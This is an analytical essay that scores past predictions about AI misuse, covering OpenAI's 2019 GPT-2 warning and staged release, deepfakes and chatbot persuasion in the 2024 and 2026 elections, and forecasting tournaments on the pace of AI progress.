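Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. His main worry was astroturfing, in which a company or government fakes grassroots support for its position. Human writers are expensive, and cheap automated posts are easy to spot because they repeat the same text, but a model like GPT-2 could produce endless short, varied comments at almost no cost. He thought the model "probably won't break the internet" but could make it a much worse place.

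Zelikman also cited test results against the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, the model scored a perplexity of 8.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The previous record was 99, and humans score about 1 to 2. On a test of Wikipedia articles the gain was much smaller, from 18.3 to 17.48, though the earlier record-holder was trained specifically on that collection. Zelikman conceded that the improvement came mostly from more data and computing power. The critics were right that the method was familiar, but the results were considerably better than "nothing special" implied.

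Zhang and Zelikman disagreed most about how the public would adapt. Zhang compared text generators with Photoshop, which lost much of its power to deceive once everybody knew about it, and wanted to make the technology as widely known as possible. Zelikman replied that people have never communicated mainly through photographs. If nobody could trust written comments, Zelikman argued, websites might have to verify every user's identity, or people might have to retreat into small circles of those they already knew.

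### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and monitoring how people used them. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the February policy, in which OpenAI had promised only further public discussion after six months.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version public | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
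|---|---|---|---|
| February | small | 124 million | not reported |
| May | medium | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | large | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | full | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's text. OpenAI reported them in November and gave the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to publish the full model. The large version had scored 0.65 points higher than the medium one, and the full version scored 0.19 points higher than the large one. By this measure, holding back the full model between August and November offered little protection, because a version almost as convincing was already public.

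The same research undermined Zhang's view that nobody could directly misuse the output. In an earlier experiment by the Cornell team, which OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had periodically selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the result is better evidence of what a human operator could do with GPT-2 than of what fully automatic propaganda could achieve.

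Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested misuse more directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on chosen texts) for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models produced propaganda for each. This was good evidence that GPT-2 could generate propaganda, but the work was done in a laboratory and didn't test whether people outside it would believe the propaganda or act on it.

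OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used on its own. In August the company had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing, and one post in a hundred comes from a machine. Among 10,000 posts, it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. These figures lend some support to Howard's claim, made to The Verge, that machine-written prose could fill the web and would be impossible to filter, but only to the part about filtering.

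OpenAI nevertheless reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) sorted potential attackers into people with little skill, moderately skilled programmers, and well-funded groups such as those that states sponsor. For the two less skilled groups, they monitored public forums where people organize disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misuse, including for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code for it. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed them to media coverage of OpenAI's February warning.

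Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". OpenAI was admitting, within the year, that it had expected trouble too soon. The finding is weaker for governments and sophisticated criminals, because they don't plan on public forums. The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but they didn't know the results.

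### Scoring the claims twice

The natural period for judging the warning runs to the end of 2020 for GPT-2 itself, a little over a year after the full model was publicly released, and to 2026 for text generators as a class. The main source for both periods is Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and co-wrote the original warning. Clark (2024) looked back on the episode in *Import AI 375*, by which time he worked at Anthropic, another AI developer.

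Clark wrote that all four misuses on the 2019 list had happened, but mostly "with significantly better AI systems that came out far later". He also thought the consequences had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected, and wrote that "the internet still has integrity". His admissions about timing and severity are more believable because they count against his own side. His claim that the misuses occurred supports his side, and he gave no cases or counts to back it up.

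Clark's assessment also dates from June 2024. His conclusion about whether people would do these things still holds in 2026, since misuse that had occurred by then still counts. But AI systems have improved a great deal since, so his conclusion about severity can't be assumed to hold. Judging severity in 2026 would take recent measurements of machine-written spam, content farms and influence operations.

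| Claim | Made by | GPT-2, to the end of 2020 | Text generators, to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could use it for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam | OpenAI, Howard | possible in tests; little sign of real misuse | right on all four, by Clark's account |
| The danger is close and serious | OpenAI, by its decision | wrong on the available evidence | late, and milder than feared by mid-2024; severity since then open |
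| The model is nothing special | Lipton, The Next Web | right about the method, wrong about the results | not a claim about later systems |
| Nobody could directly misuse the samples | Zhang | doubtful after the Cornell tests | not a claim about later systems |
| The public will adapt, as it did to Photoshop | Zhang | too early to tell | consistent with events to mid-2024, cause unproven |
| Withholding won't stop others from building it | Anandkumar | right | right |
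| The announcement was a publicity stunt | Chollet, Anandkumar | undecided | undecided |
| Secrecy will spread and harm research | EFF, Anandkumar, Zhang | spread, yes; harm unmeasured | harm unmeasured |

The critics' best forecast was that others would replicate GPT-2, which OpenAI had also foreseen. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers, but students at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Clark later suspected that the slow release had encouraged the copying, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $50,000 to about $250 in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast.

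The fear that secrecy would spread also had some basis. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their text generator, GROVER, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, kept some of its models private. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it gave users access through its own platform, which Shevlane considers a more radical break with normal scientific publication than staged release. It is harder to judge whether the secrecy harmed research overall, because OpenAI gave four universities access to study GPT-2 and their work produced much of the evidence above.

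OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back is unlikely to be the reason it did so little damage, though the company's defenders might say it was. The 774-million-parameter version was public from August 2019 and the full version from November, and the misuse that Clark describes still came mostly from much later systems. Withholding the model may have delayed some misuse in the first few months, but it can't explain why there was so little in 2020.

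### Is it fair to count what came later?

Counting later systems is fair to OpenAI in one respect, because its 2019 list was about "these models" and the company said it was worried about large language models in general. But the post had no deadline, so the extra time needs a limit. Clark wrote that OpenAI in 2019 had seen the misuses as "imminent", which gives a rough limit, and by that standard the warning was years early.

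Lipton argued that GPT-2 didn't justify special treatment in February 2019, so it would be unfair to cite ChatGPT against him. He agreed with OpenAI on the wider question of misuse, and even Zhang wrote that the company was right to raise the possibility. Very few of the named critics denied that people would eventually use text generators to deceive, so OpenAI earns little credit over them for predicting this. Spam, impersonation and fake news already existed, and a cheaper tool was likely to attract the same people.

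OpenAI did less well on the details of its forecast, which are a better test of foresight. Clark thinks the most disruptive use of language models has probably been low-grade content that people publish to make money, which wasn't on the list. He also admits that he and his colleagues had imagined an "evil OpenAI" with similar skills and resources, when in practice misuse grew once simple interfaces such as ChatGPT let anyone use the technology. Howard made the same mistake in expecting a foreign power to be the most likely culprit. Solaiman and colleagues did warn in November 2019 that an easy public interface could enable unskilled people to do harm, but they wrote that the timing was hard to predict.

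The critics were closer to the truth about whether GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold in 2019. OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading, but wrong about how soon it would matter and, at least until 2024, how much.

Neither side's calibration can be measured, because nobody in the dispute gave a probability. Howard came closest with "sure", but he gave no date. Nobody cited a forecast by superforecasters or a forecasting platform either, so independent forecasters can't be scored. A useful question in February 2019 would have named a model, an event and a deadline, such as whether investigators would trace a large spam campaign to GPT-2 before 2021. Lipton and Howard could both have answered it with a probability, and they might have disagreed less than their articles suggest.

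## Who was right about deepfakes and elections?

OpenAI's 2019 list of ways people might misuse GPT-2 began with misleading news articles. By 2023 AI systems could also produce convincing pictures, voices and video, and more than 60 countries were due to hold elections in 2024. Warnings about deepfakes in those elections could therefore be checked by a set date, unlike the GPT-2 warning.

### What people warned about

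On May 16, 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman whether Americans should worry that campaigns or foreign governments would use language models to predict what voters think and then steer them. Altman said this was one of his greatest concerns because "we're going to face an election next year and these models are getting better" (CNN, 2023). According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he worried about the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade, and about one-on-one "interactive disinformation". He also expected people to adapt. He told Hawley that Photoshopped images had fooled people for a while until they learned to suspect them, and that AI would be "like that, but on steroids".

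Altman gave no probability and did not predict that AI would decide an election. He was describing persuasive chatbots, while most of the later argument was about deepfakes. He claimed that AI would be good at persuading people in conversation, and made a vaguer claim about harm to the 2024 election.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media was not protecting people from false AI-generated content. A group of campaign technologists quoted him in The Information and replied that they weren't so sure. In February 2024, major technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to combat deceptive AI content in elections. In an analysis for the conference, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler (2024) noted that industry leaders had themselves expressed concern that their AI could "sway elections".

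Gary Marcus was also alarmed. He told Senator Hawley that the risk was worse than the scenario Hawley had described, because AI systems might manipulate people directly, perhaps without anyone intending it. The skeptics on this question were mostly academics who study misinformation or AI.

In January 2024, a survey seemed to show that experts agreed with the warnings. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks over the next two years. The report warned that their widespread use around elections "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments" and that unrest could follow, ranging from violent protests to terrorism.

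The ranking measured how severe people in the World Economic Forum's own network expected each risk to be, which is narrower than the headlines implied. For its *Global Risks Perception Survey 2023-2024* (2024), the Forum surveyed people from business, government, universities, international bodies and civil society between September 4 and October 9, 2023, and 1,312 of them rated at least one risk on a severity scale from 1 to 7. The misinformation item covered every kind of misinformation, including misinformation made without AI.

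In another question, the Forum gave respondents a list of 20 risks and asked them to pick up to five that were most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2024. Of the 1,490 who answered, 53% picked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation, which put it second to extreme weather at 66%. The Forum didn't ask how likely respondents thought each crisis was, so nobody can check their calibration. Someone who gave AI misinformation a 10% chance of causing a crisis could still have picked it. Probably few of the respondents were specialists in misinformation, because the Forum recruits broadly.

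### Why the skeptics expected little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave the most systematic reply in *Misinformation reloaded?*, arguing that the fears were overblown. A fake can change an election only if somebody makes it, voters see it, and it alters what they think or do. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) makes fakes cheaper to produce, but the three researchers argued that production had never been the obstacle.

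They first argued that demand for misinformation is limited. The internet already holds far more of it than anyone reads, much of it free, yet the average user consumes very little. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they look for it because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. More supply would matter only if these people couldn't find enough false stories now, and nothing suggests that they can't. An extra million fakes must also compete for the same limited hours of reading and viewing.

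They thought better quality would not help misinformation much either, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. Reliable outlets can use AI too. Drawing on earlier work by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, they calculated that AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news before people's consumption of misinformation grew more than their consumption of reliable news. The number is so large because people read much more reliable news than misinformation. If someone reads 50 reliable articles for every false one, and AI makes reliable articles 1% more appealing so that the person reads half an article more, false articles would need to become 50% more appealing to gain the same half article.

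A propagandist still has to pay to reach each voter with a personalized message. Persuading people is also difficult, and experiments on targeted political advertising had found small effects at best.

When Meta released its language model LLaMA in 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton predicted that it would not lead to a large increase in misinformation. In a later essay, they argued that the main obstacle for influence operations is distribution, because AI makes it easier to create a false story but not to get people to see it. They also argued that false stories mainly convince people who already agree with them, and that these people don't need a high-quality fake.

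The argument is strongest for propagandists who have no audience. Prominent politicians have one, but in 2024 they had little need for AI to spread falsehoods. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, cited as an example Donald Trump's false claim that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. He spread it through speeches, interviews and social media posts, and by October more than half of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

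Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged two gaps. Most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and they couldn't rule out larger harm elsewhere. In a footnote, they mentioned chatbots that might befriend people online and then feed them misinformation, but they left these out of the analysis as speculative. That danger was close to the one Altman had described to the Senate, so the best-known skeptical paper did not really address his warning. Like Altman, the three researchers gave no probability or deadline.

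### What the crowds thought

Forecasting platforms published numerical forecasts for a few related questions. For two of these questions, Metaculus published a baseline score, from which readers can calculate the crowd's average forecast over the life of the question.

| Event | Last crowd forecast | Average recovered from the score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a national U.S. candidate in 2018 gets 2 million views | 20% | about 23% | no |
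| A politician blames a deepfake for losing a major G20 election before 2025 | 1% | about 65% | no |
| Meta's 2023 reports indicate that a language model may have served an influence operation | 16% | not available | no |
| Meta claims AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior" aimed at the 2024 U.S. presidential election | 66% | not available | no ruling found |

On Metaculus' question *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, 81 forecasters collectively gave a 20% probability. The event did not happen, so their Brier score was 0.04.

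The crowd did much worse on Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), although its closing forecast of 1% looks accurate. The question opened on May 23, 2023, a week after Altman's testimony, and attracted 187 forecasters. The crowd's baseline score was −51.7, about what a steady forecast of 65% would earn. Such a forecast would have a Brier score of 0.42.

The real forecast surely varied. A crowd that stood at 95% for a third of the period and at 10% for the rest would have ended with nearly the same score, though its average forecast would have been only about 38%. The score therefore shows that the crowd was badly overconfident for a substantial time, but not that it expected the event throughout. The question was also about what a losing politician would say, and a politician could blame a deepfake that had changed no votes or keep quiet about one that had.

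The other two questions depended on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The crowd's final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* was 16%, and the event didn't happen. Even a statement that a language model "may" have helped run an operation would have counted as a yes.

The outcome of Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) is less clear. The quoted term is Meta's name for networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people. The forecast stood at 73% at one point and at 66% when the question closed on December 31, 2024. Metaculus planned to settle it by the end of March 2025, but no ruling has been found. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Meta put AI content at less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated during major elections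 that year, including those in the United States, India and Britain. Meta had an interest in a low number, and even an accurate one wouldn't settle the question, because a single AI-driven network would have been enough for a yes. The 66% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.12 if the answer was yes and 0.44 if it was no.

None of the three resolved questions asked whether AI would change an election result, and three are too few to test the crowds' calibration.

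### Counting the fakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan checked their own prediction. They reviewed all 78 cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether the maker of each had meant to deceive. They found no such intent in 39. Some were parodies, some were wrong answers from chatbots, and in 19 of the 22 campaign uses the apparent aim was to improve the campaign's material. One California candidate who had lost his voice used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters.

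Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in any of the 39 deceptive cases. People were already making many such "cheap fakes" without AI. Somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in misinformation about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

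The cost estimate is good evidence that these particular fakes did not need AI, but weaker evidence about fakes made in bulk. A thousand fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000, and AI can make them for almost nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that voters can't watch a thousand fakes, so limited attention would still limit their effect.

Their sample was also incomplete, as they recognized. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) gathered 231 deepfakes from social media around the American presidential election alone, between May and December 2024, nearly three times the number *Wired* had found worldwide. They found that deepfakes became more frequent before key election events and that likes and comments surged in the same periods. So some voters saw the fakes and reacted to them. But a like doesn't show whether the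 person believed the fake, enjoyed it as a joke or already supported the side it favored, and Postiglione and colleagues did not measure votes.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay returned to the subject in 2025 with a longer review, *Don't Panic (Yet)*. In *Generative AI and elections*, an excerpt published by the Reuters Institute, they conceded that cheap, lifelike fakes probably help liars more than they help newsrooms, because newsrooms have reputations to lose. They still thought the advantage would matter little, since people judge a video mostly by who shares it. A shaky phone clip from the BBC is more convincing than a polished one from a stranger. They also cited experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts in which messages written by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, persuaded people, but tailoring the messages to the individual produced no statistically significant gain.

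Kapoor, Narayanan, Simon and Altay were all assessing their own predictions. Carr and Köhler are a more useful check because they expected AI to become a serious threat to elections and had no reason to play it down. They reviewed the year's elections up to September 2024 and compared the results with opinion polls. They found no clear sign that AI had swung any of the elections and judged its impact so far negligible. Their review ended before the American presidential election, but PolitiFact later concluded that AI had not played an outsized role in spreading misinformation there either.

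### Slovakia, New Hampshire and the limits of measurement

The most troubling case happened in Slovakia in late 2023. An AI-generated recording appeared in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the election. Days later the party lost in an upset. Carr and Köhler call the recording's role uncertain, and it will probably stay uncertain, because nobody can know how the election would have gone without it.

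In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many people believed the president was phoning them to keep them at home, and point out that a human impersonator could have made the same recording. Also in January 2024, a China-based operation used deepfake videos to spread hoaxes about Taiwan's outgoing president. Microsoft called this the first confirmed case of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election.

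These cases show that people tried to influence elections with deepfakes, but not whether they succeeded. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't encounter the fake, which elections rarely allow. If one in a hundred of the people called in New Hampshire had stayed home as a result, 250 votes would have been lost, far too few for any poll to detect but enough to decide a very close local race. The 2024 elections are therefore good evidence against large effects but almost none against small ones.

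Deepfakes can also do damage without fooling anyone, by giving politicians an excuse to dismiss genuine recordings. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. An Indian candidate claimed that a recording of him criticizing his own party was a deepfake, although independent fact-checkers found it authentic. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that politicians had been denying genuine recordings long before generative AI, and that whether people believe the denials depends on partisanship. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of AI and limit their own conclusion to political misinformation.

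On the danger as people described it for 2024, the skeptics were closer to the truth than Schmidt or the Forum's report. Altman's "concern" was too vague to be proved wrong. If convincing fakes could easily swing elections, somebody could have done it for a few hundred dollars. Developers could argue that their precautions kept 2024 quiet, since the companies had signed their accord and, by the end of the American campaign, Google and OpenAI had restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the election. But those safeguards did nothing to stop cheap fakes, which were far more common and also had no clear effect on the results.

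Carr and Köhler offered four explanations for the quiet year. One, voters' habits, is essentially the skeptics' argument that most partisans hold firm preferences and disinformation reaches few undecided people. The others were new laws and company rules, campaigns' fear for their reputations, and technology that was not yet good enough. Those three could all fade with time. If they were the reason for the quiet year, more capable AI and bolder campaigns should have made a visible difference by the next big American election.

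### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns did become bolder. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising in the United States, counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI in May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that the count had risen to 164 by September, with just under $80 million spent on them. A week before the vote on November 3, the totals had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million. The final estimate of spending was at least $187 million. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026), an article by a law firm, puts the figure for the entire 2024 election cycle at less than $50,000.

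These totals are minimums because the researchers identify AI ads from news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI, and only 27% of the ads they had found by late October carried a disclaimer. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz said they catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. The count also includes ads that used AI openly or for minor effects, so not all of the $187 million went to deceptive ads.

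After the election, strategists generally thought the AI-generated ads had made little difference. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), an NPR report published by KPBS, the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle said that many were too absurd to work as intended. One showed the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed and other left-wing politicians hiding in a Trojan horse. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser said no AI ad had stayed with him, though he thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's message.

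This is opinion, and the election results add little evidence for or against it. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, but the president's party usually does badly in midterms anyway. In Texas, Ken Paxton's side ran an AI ad showing his Republican rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the primary. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost the general election. These two results don't show that AI ads work in primaries and fail in general elections.

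The midterms do expose a weakness in the distribution argument. Reaching voters still cost money, but campaigns with large advertising budgets could pay for it. Simon and Altay had also been reassured by the restraint of trusted news outlets, but in 2026 the fakes often came from candidates, whom their own supporters presumably trust. In such cases, the argument rests on the claim that voters are hard to persuade, and nobody has published a measurement of these ads that would test it.

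Some evidence suggests that obvious fakes can still mislead. In a North Carolina state senate race, Republican Michael Lee ran an ad, labeled as AI-generated, that showed his opponent, yoga-studio owner Jessica Bichler, in physically impossible poses. Lee said voters were smart enough to recognize a parody. Bichler told NPR that her supporters had asked how Lee got into her studio and why she had let him film her. They had believed the footage was real, though that doesn't mean they changed their votes.

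*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives got almost 100 fabricated stories to small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them. In this case, easier production did help with distribution, because good writing under a plausible byline persuaded editors to publish the stories. OpenAI reported the operation in October and said it had stopped it. It is unknown how many people read the stories or whether any of them voted differently.

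Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported that before the vote, experts had also feared people would stop trusting genuine material. According to researchers at the University of California San Diego, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. The figure measures worry, some of which the warnings may have caused. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections*, cite a study of the 2024 campaign in which people who consumed more news about AI were more worried about its role in election misinformation. They argue that such alarm could itself reduce trust in elections.

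### Chatbots against debating champions

The most direct test of Altman's capability claim came in June 2026 with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint from Oxford University and the UK's AI Security Institute. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, and they rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

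The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, received payment for research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
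| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the gain could be due to chance. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so its advantage extends beyond questionnaire answers.

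Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the AI's lead largely to how much it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. This matters for elections because a voter who gets an unexpected campaign text may not read 294 words.

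These results weaken the skeptics' claim that persuasion would remain hard. Simon and Altay's review relied partly on Hackenburg's earlier work with single messages, and conversation has proved more persuasive. One chat with the AI produced a shift of about 13 points relative to the control group, which is not a small effect. Altman was right to single out one-on-one persuasion, even though no sign of it appeared in the 2024 results.

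The distribution argument holds up better. The participants had already agreed to chat, whereas a campaign has to find people who are willing. If one in a hundred of the people it contacts has such a conversation, a 13-point shift among those who do averages 0.13 points across everyone contacted. The experiment also measured opinions on policies, which people give up more easily than a party they have supported for years.

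The skeptics' argument about distribution gives little reassurance about chatbots that already have a large audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that campaigns and covert operations reportedly now use AI for two-way conversations with voters. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to compete for attention or buy advertising, and its users start the conversation themselves. The deepfakes and ads counted in 2024 and 2026 don't show whether the skeptics' argument holds for such chatbots.

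## Who judged the pace of AI progress best?

Most warnings about AI include a guess about how fast it will progress. Anyone who warned of persuasive chatbots in the 2024 elections assumed that such chatbots would exist by then, and a government that wants safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks has to guess when models will be able to carry them out. OpenAI's 2019 warning about text generators was wrong mainly about timing. A forecaster who regularly misjudges when new capabilities will arrive will tend to warn of their dangers too late or too early.

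Forecasters have published many more numbers about the speed of AI progress than about its harms, and no group was the most accurate on every kind of claim. In forecasts of AI test scores, superforecasters underestimated progress, domain experts underestimated it by less, and an online crowd already worried about AI came closest. In their most dramatic claims with dates attached, developers mostly predicted advances too early.

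### Four surprises in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct comparison of superforecasters with domain experts. It rewarded its 169 participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made the last changes to their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

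AI did better than most participants expected on three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to these results.

| Outcome | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | problems from mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
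| Score on MMLU | multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | six proof problems | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because the gold medal happened, the superforecasters' Brier score on that question is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Their logarithmic penalties are −ln 0.023, or 3.77, and −ln 0.086, or 2.45. A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic penalty of 0.69, so both groups did very badly. The superforecasters' Brier score is only 14% worse than the experts', but their logarithmic penalty is 54% worse, because they gave the event about a quarter of the probability that the experts did.

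The percentages for the benchmark scores are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. For a well-calibrated forecaster, such figures would average about 50% over many questions, so the experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is not a failure. The superforecasters' figures for MATH and MMLU are more worrying, because those results landed in the top tenth of their forecast range, which should happen only one time in ten. But the same few language models drove all these scores, so the misses aren't independent evidence.

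Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly equivalent to the third percentile.

The Olympiad forecasts show how a group can do worse than another on a famous event and still tie with it overall. Each time an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 2.3% chance scores slightly better than one who gave it 8.6%. After the gold medal, the lower forecaster would need 18 such non-events to catch up on the Brier score and 20 on the logarithmic score. Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

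The domain experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 0.60 million tons a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology, although the AI and climate experts were mostly different people.

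The individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the existing trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over assuming no change but not over extending the trend. The choice of questions helped both simple methods, since many questions concerned rare events or quantities that move slowly. Still, anyone who claims special insight into the pace of AI should at least be able to forecast it better than a simple extension of the past trend does.

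Superforecasters underrated AI progress, but the tournament doesn't show that they also underrate its dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from any cause, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. When the institute compared people's short-run accuracy with their long-run risk estimates, the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried than expected by chance. One of the next relevant questions resolves in 2030, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom is to say whether artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will say yes, and experts gave 9%.

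### Who had noticed the latest results?

The experts' advantage on AI may come largely from keeping up with the news. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began paying for forecasts of AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021. In the first year, all his forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. They expected the best model to score about 12.7% by mid-2022, but it scored 50.3%. Most of that jump came from Minerva, a model announced in the summer of 2022, which raised the record from 7% to 50%.

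The tournament was already under way by then. In its first stage, superforecasters put only a 5% chance on MATH scores above 55% in 2024, which left almost no room for progress beyond what Minerva had just achieved. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) says this was because they missed the Minerva result, though he allows that they may have run out of time. The AI experts avoided this mistake, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva. Some participants later read Steinhardt's blog and cited his first-year results as a warning against expecting too little progress.

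Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, the forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform. His own forecasts held up well, with the June 2023 MATH score landing at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU score at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but their range for MMLU fell well short of the actual score.

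However, he was grading his own forecasts on two benchmarks. The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so he had to judge its participants against Metaculus' later forecast instead of actual results. The institute's final figures for MATH and MMLU have since confirmed that the experts did better than the superforecasters, but they don't show whether Metaculus did better than either group.

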